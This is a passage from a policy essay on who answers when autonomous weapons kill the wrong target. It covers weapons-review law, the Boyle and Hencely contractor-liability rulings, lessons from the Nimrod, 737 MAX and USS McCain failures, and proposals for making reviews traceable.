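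Article 36 doesn't mention damage, so a party to the Protocol breaches the treaty by adopting the munition without any review, even in peacetime and even if nobody ever fires it. Bo and colleagues class the review as a "facilitative" duty, meaning one that helps states to obey the rules on weapons and attacks. Article 36 doesn't bind states outside the Protocol.

A careless review is harder to judge. Article 36 requires the state to "determine" whether the weapon is lawful. A lawyer who signs a file without reading it has arguably not done this, while one who studies good evidence but reaches the wrong conclusion probably has. For cases in between, one could borrow due diligence, a standard of care that international lawyers apply to other duties in the laws of war, though they disagree about what it requires. A reasonable test would be whether the reviewers asked for the evidence a competent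 reviewer would have wanted. Reviewers who approved the munition without asking what it hit in the two failed launches would fail this test.

It may be easier to prove that a weapon was never reviewed than that the attack itself was unlawful. The laws of war forbid making civilians "the object of attack", and some lawyers think this covers only deliberate attacks. On their view, an attack doesn't break that rule if the munition misidentifies a civilian lorry as a launcher, although using the munition recklessly could amount to an indiscriminate attack.

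A responsible state must end the breach, promise not to repeat it where circumstances require, and make full reparation for the injury it caused. To obtain compensation for the lorry driver's family, the driver's government would probably have to show that a proper review would have prevented the death, but the evidence is in a file that the other state keeps secret. States that have suffered no injury can also raise a breach if the obligation protects a collective interest. But most parties to the Protocol have no known review procedure, so they have little reason to complain about another party's.

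Crootof favours state liability because so often nobody is found guilty under criminal law. The term "war torts" compares the wrong to an ordinary civil wrong, for which the state would pay. This would be better for the family than a failed prosecution, but it wouldn't identify the person who should have noticed the pipes, and an official whose ministry pays from general taxation may never hear about the case. Boulanin and colleagues add that state and criminal responsibility both depend on investigators being able to trace the weapon's effects to human agents. An army that keeps no record of who approved what therefore weakens claims against itself as well as against its officials.

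### How an approval can protect everyone

The victims of a defective product can often sue the manufacturer, but American law gives military contractors a special defence. The U.S. Supreme Court set it out in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off Virginia Beach in 1983 but drowned because he couldn't get out. His father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outwards, so water pressure held it shut. A jury awarded $725,000. An appeals court overturned the award, and the Supreme Court sent the case back to that court with a rule for deciding it.

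Under this rule, nobody can use state law to hold a contractor liable for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions are met:

- The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The contractor warned the government about dangers that the contractor knew of and the government did not.

The Court reasoned that choosing a military design involves judgement, including trade-offs between safety and fighting power, and that juries shouldn't second-guess that judgement. It also expected contractors to add the cost of lawsuits to their prices, so the government would end up paying for its own protected decisions. The duty to warn exists because a contractor would otherwise have a reason to keep quiet about risks.

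Suppose the loitering munition kills somebody and the family sues in an American court.

1. The army's specification describes the recognition software in detail, including the match threshold and the kinds of training images. An official has approved it.
2. The company delivers software that conforms.
3. The company reports every danger it knows about. It doesn't know about the pipes, because its engineers never tested a lorry carrying them. It has met all three conditions, so the family can't recover for the defective design.
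4. The family tries to sue the government. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows claims for the negligence of government employees, but it excludes discretionary decisions, and the Court counts choosing a weapon's design as one. The Act also excludes claims that arise from combat in wartime or in a foreign country. If the victim was an American soldier on duty, a 1950 decision called *Feres* bars the claim as well.
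5. The family considers suing the official who approved the specification. Federal law generally turns a negligence claim against an official into a claim against the government, which is immune.

The official's approval has helped free the company from liability, but neither the official nor the government has taken that liability on, so no one bears it. The Court allowed this deliberately, because it thought it made little sense to protect the government when it builds equipment itself but not when it pays a company to build it.

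That reasoning is fair if an official weighed the danger and accepted it for a military purpose. Dissenting, Justice William Brennan pointed out that the approval might be only a "rubber stamp" from somebody who never noticed the defect or lacked the expertise to find it. The duty to warn doesn't solve this problem, because it covers only what the contractor knows. It removes the incentive to hide a known danger but leaves some incentive not to look for one, since a company that never tests its weapon on pipe lorries has nothing to report about them.

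The Court considered a stricter rule, under which a contractor that took a substantial part in the design would have had to warn of the design's risks and of any safer alternatives it could reasonably have known about. The Court rejected this rule because it might discourage contractors from helping with design. For software trained on data, the stricter rule looks better, because the company usually knows far more about the software than the army does.

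### What changed in 2026

In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*, decided on 22 April 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court made clear that the defence covers less than contractors had hoped. In 2016 a Taliban operative who worked for one of Fluor's subcontractors blew himself up at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, killing five people and permanently disabling Winston Hencely, a soldier. The Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise the man as its contract required. A federal appeals court nevertheless dismissed Hencely's claim, reasoning that contractors working under military command in wartime were protected even when they disobeyed instructions.

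The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. It read *Boyle* as protecting a contractor only if the government directed the thing that the victim is suing over. Contractors are generally not protected if the government bought a stock model, or if its specifications didn't mention the feature that caused the harm. In the Court's example, taken from *Boyle*, an air conditioner manufacturer remains liable for leaving out a safety feature if the government specified only how much cooling it needed.

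Recognition software may often resemble the air conditioner. An army might specify that the munition must identify launchers with 99 per cent accuracy and leave the software's training to the company. The company could then hardly argue that the army had ordered software that confuses pipes with rockets. This would help the victims in the example above, where the detailed specification protected the company.

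But a careful review could have the opposite effect. Suppose the reviewer reads about the pipe lorries, decides the munition is still worth having and approves it in writing with that flaw. The company can then say the government made the choice. Morally, responsibility should move to the official who knowingly accepted the danger. In an American civil court, it would move to a government that the family can't sue. The company would be safer with a well-informed reviewer than with an ignorant one, and the family would be worse off.

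Courts haven't yet decided whether accepting a known error rate counts as directing it. *Hencely* was about supervising workers on a base, and the Court said *Boyle* did not squarely govern it. Justice Samuel Alito warned in dissent that such trials could expose sensitive documents and make commanders defend their decisions before a jury. A trial over the munition would raise the same worry, because the test results showing what the company knew are likely to be secret.

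Congress could change the rule again. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor ... Are Not Preempted* (August 2026) listed options that included restoring broad protection for contractors, limiting that protection to those who follow specific government directions, and leaving the matter to the courts.

### Would liability make reviews better?

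Professional discipline may be a more realistic threat to a careless reviewer than any court case. American military law punishes officers who neglect their duties, and a bar association can discipline a lawyer for incompetent advice. Neither requires proof that the reviewer intended to harm anyone. But someone has to start the proceedings, and outsiders can't complain about an opinion they have never seen. The reviewer's superior could act, but may be the person who wanted the munition approved quickly.

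Political accountability has a similar weakness, because the reviewer is much less visible than the minister. A parliamentary committee can question the minister who bought the munition, and the minister may lose office over it. The White House memorandum of June 2026 likewise makes commanders and agency heads accountable, so a reviewer's mistake would have political consequences mainly for them.

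Some evidence suggests that liability changes behaviour. A few days after *Hencely*, Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that defence contractors were poised to reconsider how they handle risk and price their contracts. A company that might have to compensate the lorry driver's family has a reason to include lorries carrying pipes in its tests. But it could instead charge more and do no new testing, so higher prices alone wouldn't show that weapons had become safer.

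Reviewers might react worse than companies to being held responsible, because they gain nothing personally from approving a weapon. A reviewer who could lose her career over any mistaken attack would be tempted to refuse everything new. She might also attach so many conditions that every accident looks like misuse, or stop writing down her doubts because an investigator could find them. Her ministry might ask operators to sign a statement accepting responsibility, which would protect her by making them scapegoats.

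Discipline should depend on whether the reviewer read the test report, asked what went wrong in the failed launches and set limits that a unit could actually follow, because she can control these things but can't control whether the munition hits a lorry three years later. Under this standard, she could be punished for signing a file she hadn't read, even if the munition never harmed anyone, but not for an accident that followed a proper review.

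The victims would still need compensation, and few reviewers could afford to pay it, so the company or the state would have to. Congress would have to waive some of the US government's immunity to make it pay, but the options the Congressional Research Service lists concern only contractors.

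## What happened when certified systems failed?

As of December 2026, no public inquiry is known to have traced a death caused by an autonomous weapon back through the weapon's review file. Ukraine has documented the three deaths at the Zaporizhzhia gas station, but it can't read whatever Russian officials wrote about the drone before they used it. Official inquiries followed the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the USS Vincennes's attack on an airliner in 1988, but none is known to have published what weapon reviewers had understood. People still dispute how far the crews in these cases relied on automation.

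The best evidence therefore comes from other systems that killed people after officials had approved them. A British patrol aircraft, an American airliner and an American destroyer are useful examples because outside investigators found out what the people behind each system had known.

### The Nimrod and Hazard H73

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Helmand Province in Afghanistan, soon after mid-air refuelling. All 14 people aboard died. Fuel had most probably overflowed during the refuelling and touched a very hot pipe, in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. Design changes in about 1969, 1979 and 1989 had created this danger in stages.

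The Nimrod had a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are under control. British rules had required one for military aircraft since 2002. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote most of the Nimrod's safety case. The defence ministry's Nimrod team finished it, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. An autonomous weapon would probably also involve a company that knows the design, officials who approve it and specialists who check the evidence.

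The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official investigation, *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the executive summary, which shows how each organisation dealt with Hazard H73, the risk of a fire from the hot pipe:

1. BAE's staff didn't properly assess H73. They left it "Open" and "Unclassified", along with a large share of the other hazards. In all, 40 per cent were still open and 30 per cent unclassified.
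2. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the task, and deliberately didn't disclose how many hazards it had left open.
3. QinetiQ's representatives signed off the work without having read any of BAE's reports.
4. The ministry's team signed it off too, without reading the reports carefully. It later classed H73 as "Tolerable".

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) adds that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its base, RAF Kinloss, had helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed.

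Nobody seems to have understood the hazard, although several people could have. The ministry's team had access to the reports, so its leader was at least "in the position to understand" the danger. This access did not protect the crew, but it helped Haddon-Cave assign blame three years later.

The officials were careless partly because the Nimrod had flown for 30 years. They assumed it was "safe anyway" and treated the safety case as paperwork. Even the rupture of a hot-air duct on another Nimrod in 2004 didn't change their minds. A new munition has no such history, but its reviewers might be just as confident if an earlier version had passed review.

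### Ten names and no convictions

Haddon-Cave criticised BAE, QinetiQ, the ministry's team and ten individuals. Three of the individuals worked for BAE, three for the ministry's team and two for QinetiQ. The other two had run the ministry's logistics organisation during years of cuts and reorganisation, which he thought had distracted people from safety. SKYbrary's *Nimrod Review* records that he said he had named people only where this was necessary, fair, proportionate and in the public interest.

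The investigator did not blame only the most junior person involved. According to The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash*, he also blamed a wing commander for handing the whole project to a civilian official who lacked the experience to manage it. A good test of whether an investigator is tracing responsibility is whether they look beyond the last person who handled the work.

Criminal proceedings produced no conviction. In March 2011 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2011) reported that investigators were about to refer one officer's case to prosecutors, and that the widows had won £15 million in compensation. The officer, the former leader of the ministry's Nimrod team, never faced disciplinary action. In *Silence thwarts justice for Nimrod victims*, Owen reports that the mother of one of the dead said RAF investigators had told her that the officer answered "no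 comment" to every question and that BAE employees sent identical letters declining to help. There was no realistic prospect of a conviction.

### Making somebody accept the risk by name

The Military Aviation Authority's *Strengthening Air Safety* explains that the ministry then adopted two of Haddon-Cave's main recommendations. The ministry created the authority to regulate military flying, and it introduced "duty holders", officers who are personally accountable for the safe operation of particular aircraft.

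Under the Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1020*, the head of each armed service is a duty holder and names other duty holders at two lower levels. These appointees must have relevant experience and formally accept their responsibilities. One of them, a two-star officer, owns the aircraft's safety case. If duty holders find a risk to life that they can't show to be tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, they should stop routine flying. Officers in the ordinary chain of command may not tell them how much risk to accept.

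The Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1210* requires new duty holders to review every existing hazard that could credibly kill someone and satisfy themselves that each risk is acceptable. They can't rely on a predecessor's approval alone. They must also keep auditable records of their decisions about risk.

Duty holders define an operating envelope, meaning the range of uses, crews and procedures for which they accept the risk. If an operational commander orders a flight outside it, the duty holder's responsibility ends there. A commander who plans this in advance must seek the duty holder's advice and, if the duty holder won't extend the envelope, must accept the risk and record why. A very similar rule would suit the loitering munition, with responsibility divided according to the conditions in which it was tested. The duty holder rule also usefully covers the annual budget. If somebody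 overrules a duty holder's safety objection there, a named senior person has to take responsibility for that decision, and the duty holder still doesn't have to accept the risk.

This system meets the second part of the tracing condition better than weapon reviews or senior review do, because duty holders have agreed in advance to answer for air safety. A duty holder answers for a drone that falls on a village after its engine fails, but not for one that attacks the wrong lorry. The decision to attack belongs to the operational commander, under the laws of war and the rules of engagement. A ministry could appoint a similar person to answer for a weapon's choice of targets, but RA 1020 doesn't provide for one.

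Most of the praise for duty holders comes from the ministry and the armed forces. At a 2019 conference, military speakers credited them with increasing personal accountability, though participants also wanted better understanding between aircrew and engineers. In Defence Equipment and Support's *Remembering Nimrod XV230*, from September 2026, a senior ministry engineer acknowledged "significant resource challenges" and said they must not distract from safety. Haddon-Cave had blamed that kind of distraction for much of what went wrong before the fire.

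### What Boeing left out of the manual

The Nimrod's file contained a warning that nobody acted on. The people who most needed the warning about the Boeing 737 MAX had documents that omitted it.

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. These figures come from *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), a decision by the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit. On both flights, a faulty sensor reading triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the aircraft's nose down when it calculates that the nose is too high. MCAS relied on a single sensor and could activate again after the pilots had corrected it.

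The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft but had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. A separate FAA group decided how much training pilots needed. Boeing wanted to avoid simulator training, which would have made the new model more expensive for airlines.

Boeing's engineers designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres and later extended it to low speeds. According to Boeing's 2021 agreement with prosecutors, two of its technical pilots misled the FAA's training group about this change, while other employees told different FAA officials about it. The training group removed MCAS from its report on the training pilots needed, and the manuals that airlines gave their pilots didn't explain it.

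Boeing also had evidence that pilots might react too slowly. In 2020 the transport committee of the House of Representatives reported that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS, and had considered the result catastrophic. Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would respond in about four seconds. The committee found that some of the employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test and didn't tell the agency. An army that relies on an operator to call off a munition's dive is likewise assuming that the operator will react in time.

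After the first crash, Boeing stressed that pilots already had a procedure for this kind of fault. Some American politicians later suggested that better-trained pilots would have coped. The Fifth Circuit also attributes the crashes to "pilots' unfamiliarity" with Boeing's changes. That is accurate but incomplete, because pilots can't become familiar with software that nobody has told them about. The crews' actions still mattered to some extent. American investigators agreed with the Ethiopian investigators about the role of MCAS, but complained that the Ethiopian report included too little about the crew's performance.

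### How the case against Boeing ended

In January 2021 the Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States by deceiving the regulator. It did not charge the company with killing passengers. Boeing admitted responsibility for the deception, and prosecutors agreed to defer prosecution.

Prosecutors brought only one individual to trial, Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX. His lawyers argued that he was a scapegoat and that engineers hadn't told him about the changes to MCAS. A jury acquitted him in March 2022. The verdict suggests how hard it is to prove a crime against one employee when different people in a company knew different things, though it doesn't show that nobody at Boeing was to blame.

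The victims' families had to go to court to be recognized as victims. Justice Department prosecutors believed that the passengers were not "crime victims" in the legal sense, so they hadn't consulted the families about the 2021 agreement with Boeing. The trial judge disagreed and found that the department had violated the families' rights, but he didn't set the agreement aside. Boeing had admitted responsibility in 2021, but it pleaded not guilty at a hearing in January 2023, according to the Department of Justice.

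In May 2024 prosecutors announced that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run a proper programme to prevent fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but the judge rejected the deal. According to Fortune (2025), this delay helped the company, since it could now contest the charge and prosecutors had to negotiate again. By late May 2025 prosecutors had given up on a guilty plea. Boeing would instead pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures, and could choose its own compliance consultant. Fortune (2025) reported these terms when the case ended that November.

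The judge dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025 but observed that the agreement didn't fully hold Boeing accountable (Chiem, 2025, *Judge OKs DOJ Bid To Drop Boeing 737 Max Conspiracy Case*). The Fifth Circuit rejected the families' petitions on 31 March 2026 and refused in May to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). Prosecutors could still revive the charge if Boeing breaks the new agreement. Unless they do, no court will convict the company over MCAS, even though it has admitted what its employees did.

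### A destroyer that its crew couldn't steer

At 5.24 am on 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with the tanker Alnic MC near Singapore. The tanker's bow broke into compartments where sailors were sleeping. One compartment flooded in less than a minute, according to the Naval Safety Command, and only two of the 12 people inside got out. The other ten died, and 48 sailors elsewhere on the ship were injured.

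The Navy had given the destroyer a new touch-screen system for steering and engine control, and it had qualified the sailors who stood watch. Some of those on the bridge, though, had come from another warship with "significantly different" steering controls. Their qualifications may have been adequate for that ship, but Singapore's investigators found that nobody had compensated for the differences, according to Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision*.

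Shortly before the collision, the captain noticed that the helmsman was struggling to control both steering and speed, and ordered a second sailor to take over the engines. The crew accidentally transferred the steering as well, and the helmsman thought it had failed, although nothing was mechanically wrong with it. Because the controls for the ship's two propeller shafts weren't linked, the second sailor then slowed only one of them, which helped turn the destroyer toward the tanker.

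According to gCaptain, the captain had been using a backup mode because he distrusted the normal one. But NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* explains that the backup mode removed a safeguard against accidental transfers. His precaution against a system he knew was unreliable therefore made this mistake easier. The Patriot commanders' standby order had similarly failed to prevent the second shootdown.

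The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent American agency, found that the touch-screen design had made the operators' errors more likely. The ship's written instructions didn't describe how to transfer control between stations, according to the findings reprinted in PassageMaker. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It listed as contributing factors the crew's confusion and their failure to follow the emergency procedure for a loss of steering.

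The courts-martial dealt only with people on the ship. The captain pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty in May 2018, after prosecutors dropped a charge of negligent homicide. A chief petty officer responsible for training sailors on the console also pleaded guilty to dereliction. The Navy also held senior officers accountable, removing the commander of its Seventh Fleet and several others after a series of accidents in 2017. But no one is known to have faced a comparable penalty for designing, buying or approving the console. In 2019 the Navy decided to put mechanical throttles back on its destroyers.

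The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the human who takes the blame for a system's failure. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

The captain is an imperfect example because he chose the backup mode and had real authority over the bridge. The chief petty officer is a better one. He had a duty to train the sailors, but the instructions he had to use left out the step they got wrong.

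### When blame moved upstream

| | Nimrod XV230 | Boeing 737 MAX | USS John S. McCain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators from outside the organisation | A lawyer whom the government appointed | Accident investigators in Indonesia and Ethiopia; Congress; prosecutors | The NTSB; Singapore's accident investigators |
| Evidence against people upstream | Reports with hazards still open | Internal messages and test results | The console's design and incomplete written instructions |
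| Individuals in court | None | One, acquitted | Two from the ship, both guilty |

In all three cases, investigators could trace responsibility beyond the operators because they found specific evidence. Haddon-Cave showed that H73 was open when officials signed, and the NTSB pointed to a missing step in the instructions. But official paperwork may not be enough by itself, since much of the case against Boeing came from messages and test results that the company had never meant outsiders to see.

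The investigator's independence probably helped too. The Navy's own 2017 report emphasised complacency, overconfidence and failure to follow procedures, although it also said that sailors didn't know the console well enough. The NTSB put the Navy's oversight first among the causes. The NTSB also had longer to investigate, so independence may not explain the difference, but an organisation that investigates itself has an obvious reason to look no further than the crew.

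The 1994 crash of an RAF Chinook helicopter is a useful comparison. It hit a hillside on the Mull of Kintyre in fog, killing all 29 people aboard, and senior RAF officers found the two dead pilots grossly negligent. The government withdrew that finding in 2011 after an independent review cleared the pilots. The review blamed nobody else because the cause was still unknown. Families have since failed to force a new investigation. According to Forces News' *I'm absolutely heartbroke, Chinook crash victim's daughter says*, a High Court judge ruled that they could not bring their claim against the defence ministry. An outside investigator can clear an operator who was unfairly blamed, but can't establish who else was responsible without evidence.

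Formal independence may matter less than access. Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance* points out that Haddon-Cave had no statutory powers, worked in defence ministry premises and had some staff on loan from the ministry. He still named people, and nobody could seriously accuse him of protecting the ministry. But his inquiry depended on people voluntarily handing over documents and answering questions. The RAF's police later needed the same kind of help for a prosecution and didn't get it.

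Even good investigations had much less effect on who was punished. Only the McCain's crew members were convicted, although the NTSB attributed the accident mainly to failures above their level. This was partly because the captain had pleaded guilty a year before the NTSB published its conclusions, but the law probably mattered more. A captain has a clear personal duty for the safety of the ship, so dereliction is fairly easy to prove. The designer of a confusing screen shares the work with dozens of colleagues and usually has no such duty in criminal law.

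Safety investigators also deliberately avoid assigning blame. The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018) describes the bureau's mission as promoting safety through independent investigations, not deciding who is liable. Defenders of this approach usually argue that witnesses speak more freely when they don't expect a prosecution, and the silence after the Nimrod Review gives that argument some support. But someone else then has to decide who should answer for the failure, and after the McCain collision that was the Navy, which had its own reputation to consider.

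### Why a weapon would be harder to investigate

An autonomous weapon that attacks the wrong target will usually leave investigators with less evidence than any of these accidents did. The Nimrod investigators had to cut short their examination of the crash site because enemy forces were present, and most of the wreckage later disappeared, but they still had photographs and the recording equipment. A loitering munition blows itself up, often on ground that the other side holds. Unless it has already transmitted its images, the best record of why it selected that target may be lost.

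An army can also blame the enemy when an autonomous weapon fails. Nobody was trying to fool the 737 MAX's sensors, so a false reading pointed to a fault. But if a munition mistakes a lorry for a rocket launcher, the army can suggest that the enemy jammed the munition's link or disguised a launcher nearby. This may be true, and an investigator without access to the munition's data couldn't easily rule it out.

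Congress could publish Boeing's internal messages because, though they embarrassed the company, they wouldn't help an enemy defeat a weapon. Test reports on an autonomous weapon's target recognition might help one, so they could be kept secret. An investigator with a security clearance could read them, but the families of the dead would have to trust the investigator's conclusion without seeing the evidence for it.

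The dead in these accidents also had relatives whom governments found hard to ignore. The Nimrod's crew and the McCain's sailors served the states that investigated their deaths, and the airline passengers' families could hire American lawyers. A lorry driver killed in enemy territory had no vote in the country that approved the munition. The driver's own government may demand an inquiry, but the attacking state will probably treat the demand as propaganda.

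No standing investigator has the power to fill this gap. The NTSB could examine the McCain collision because a civilian tanker was involved. American law bars it from investigating marine accidents that involve only government vessels, so it couldn't have examined the collision if the destroyer had hit another warship. Article 90 of Additional Protocol I provides for an International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, but the commission needs the consent of the states concerned and can't force a ministry to hand over a weapon's review file. After an attack on a lorry, investigators from the driver's country might have access to the wreck and the witnesses but not to the test report that mentions pipes, which stays in the attacker's archive.

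## What would a review need to contain to satisfy the tracing condition?

Even an investigator with full access to the attacker's archive might find nobody to hold responsible. The review file could contain a sound legal opinion, a long test report and several signatures without showing who understood that the munition might attack a lorry carrying pipes. Reformers have proposed changing what reviewers ask, when they start work and what they record.

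### Asking whether people can control the weapon

The campaign group Article 36 wants reviewers to ask whether people can control a weapon, as well as whether its use would be lawful. Its discussion paper for the United Nations talks, *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), lists questions about the technology, the information the user has, the chance to intervene and accountability.

The most useful questions concern the "target profile", the sensor data that a weapon treats as the sign of a target. Reviewers would ask which military objects fit the profile, what else fits it, and how thoroughly testers have checked this in different settings. For a munition that targets rocket launchers, an accurate answer would have to list pipes among the other objects that fit. Reviewers would also ask whether a commander can know enough about the time and place of an attack to judge it, what information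 the weapon sends back after launch, and whether the commander can still switch it off.

The answers affect one another. A weapon with a broad target profile may need a smaller search area and a shorter flight than one with a narrow profile. Article 36 would also require a review when somebody connects existing equipment in a new way, such as when a formerly human-controlled armed drone starts taking its targets from a separate computer.

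The questions about accountability matter most for tracing. Reviewers would consider which procedures make someone accountable for the technical performance of the weapon and its components, in addition to the commander's responsibility for using it. They would need the army's operating plans and chain of responsibility as well as the test data, so each review would take longer and involve more people.

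The main weakness of the questions, which the group acknowledges, is that they set no standard for approval. A reviewer could answer every one honestly, conclude that commanders would know very little about where the weapon would strike, and approve it anyway. The group proposes a new legal duty to ensure meaningful human control, because it thinks reviewers otherwise have no specific basis for asking the questions. By the group's account, the Netherlands argued in 2017 that existing law and practice already require such control, partly to show that no new rule was needed. If the Dutch were right, their own reviewers could have started using the questions at once. In any case, a defence ministry can order its reviewers to ask them without a treaty.

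The group later proposed a duty closer to the tracing condition. The treaty that Article 36 (2024) recommends would require users to understand an autonomous weapon sufficiently, including what would trigger it to use force, and would ban weapons that users can't understand this well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition doesn't require the people who launch the weapon to have this understanding.

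### Starting with the design

Even good questions are of limited use once the engineers have finished. Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues (2022), in *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, say that reviews typically come late in the purchasing process, and describe an Australian project in which review started earlier. The project produced Athena AI, software that looks for people and objects that soldiers must not attack, such as wounded or surrendering fighters, and alerts the operator. It supports targeting decisions but doesn't select targets for attack by itself.

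A former military legal officer supplied scenarios involving difficult decisions with little information. Lawyers, philosophers and human factors specialists then worked with the engineers on a 70-page legal and ethical framework. The team reviews the framework every six months, considering the software's performance, changes in the law and advice from weapons review experts.

The project also keeps two records that would suit a weapon. One is a table of ethical risks that lists what must be done about each one, who must do it and when. The team goes through it at every milestone. The other links each neural network to its training data and settings, its results on footage not used in training, and the standard it had to meet.

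An investigator could use these records to find out where a particular version of the software came from and who should have dealt with a known risk. But the person who has to fix a risk may not understand how the finished software fails or expect to answer for its use, so an army would also have to name somebody who does both.

The case study is weak evidence that the method works. Five of its six authors were from the company that makes Athena AI or the research centre that helped to design it. They give no error rates, and they were relying on later tests for a robust check of the design. They say this way of working can take a company a lot of time and money, and they think it will spread only if governments require it. The purchase contract is an obvious place to do so. A note on a conference event by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, on the website of the UN's disarmament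 office, UNODA (2026), describes procurement as the phase in which officials carry out legal reviews and specify how people and machines will interact.

Early review also makes it harder for reviewers to reject a weapon. A lawyer who has spent three years improving a munition has a stake in its success and will probably struggle to tell the company that the army shouldn't buy it. A second lawyer who took no part in the design should therefore write the final opinion, even though this costs more and the second lawyer will know less about the weapon.

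### Advisers inside the companies

Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, want the United States and other NATO countries to place legal and operational advisers inside defence firms, which could consult them "at a company's discretion". Review would then take place during development instead of delaying it at the end. They expect this advice to help with legal reviews, senior review and testing, which all draw on much the same evidence.

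The argument depends on how quickly learned software can change. An army has good reason to retrain its software on recent battlefield data, but testing one version can take longer than developing the next. If reviewers find a fault only when a weapon is ready for use, engineers may have to redo every later version built on the faulty one.

Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that the training images include hardly any buses. An adviser who knows the army plans to use the munition in towns can ask for more images of buses that afternoon. Without the adviser, the problem might come up two years later in a failed test, or not at all.

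Wood and Hamilton say their plan would add neither oversight nor overhead. It seems unlikely to be free, since somebody has to pay the advisers and find lawyers who understand machine learning, but it might save money overall if it prevented a few expensive redesigns.

The absence of oversight is a bigger problem. Advisers who share an office with the engineers may start to feel the same deadline pressure, and some may hope for a job with the company later. Military advisers would start out more independent than the Boeing employees who didn't tell the regulator about a worrying simulator test, but only if the government employed them. And if the company decides when to consult its adviser, it can ask about the rules of engagement without mentioning a bad test.

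In the United States, an adviser could even weaken a victim's claim. Under *Boyle*, a contractor has to warn the government only about dangers the government doesn't already know about. A company might argue that the government knew about the buses because its adviser had seen the test results, even if the adviser never passed them on. To prevent this, the contract could require the company to send every warning in writing to a named official, even if it has already told the adviser.

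The government could also limit how long an adviser stays with one company and ban the adviser from working for that company for some years afterwards. The adviser's questions and the company's answers could go into the review file. But engineers may speak less freely to somebody whose notes go to the ministry, and frank conversation is the plan's main attraction. The plan would probably produce better weapons, but it would not by itself provide the person that the tracing condition requires, because a company can ignore its adviser, and it would be unfair to hold the adviser responsible for the company's decision.

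### Matching responsibility to authority

Engineers have also tried to turn the tracing condition into design requirements. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022) propose four properties of a system under human control. Their co-author Jeroen van den Hoven helped write the 2018 definition.

1. The system has an explicit range of situations in which it ought to operate, on moral as well as technical grounds, and it stays within them.
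2. People and software have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's limits.
3. People have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility.
4. Explicit links connect what the system does with the decisions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The paper's examples are automated cars and hiring software, but the last two properties would also be useful in a weapon review. The third property is that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. An operator who is authorized to abort an attack but has only four seconds to do so has authority without ability. A reviewer could look for such mismatches before the weapon enters service, and either give the operator more time or make somebody else responsible.

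The fourth property requires links in both directions between human decisions and their consequences. Anyone who makes a morally important decision about the system should know at the time that they are responsible for it, and others should be able to readily identify the human decisions that led to any consequence. Engineers, officials and users therefore have to log all their relevant decisions. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that this may be more demanding than the 2018 definition, but think it necessary if anybody is to inspect the tracing, which supports the demand for documented understanding.

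But even a complete log may not show who is responsible. Suppose 300 engineers record 40,000 decisions about a munition that later hits a bus. Investigators may find that eighty of these decisions contributed a little and none was clearly wrong. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recognise this as the "problem of many hands", and recording more decisions could make it worse. The log should name someone who answers for the whole munition, much as Britain's duty holders answer for the safety of an aircraft. The four properties also don't settle how much control is enough, because a system could have all four to some extent and still not be fully under meaningful human control.

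### What states agreed in Geneva

Governments have discussed some of the same ideas under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with protocols on particular kinds of weapon. In 2023 its members asked a group of experts to formulate elements of an "instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and repeatedly revised a draft, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

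The draft of 18 December 2025, CCW GGE (2025), says that states should make sure people understand an autonomous weapon's capabilities, limits and likely effects. This includes testing the weapon, including in realistic simulations, and giving suitable guidance and training to its operators and the responsible chain of command. States should also review any modification that significantly changes the weapon's effects or how it identifies, selects or engages targets. The draft encourages them to exchange information about their practices, subject to national security and commercial secrecy.

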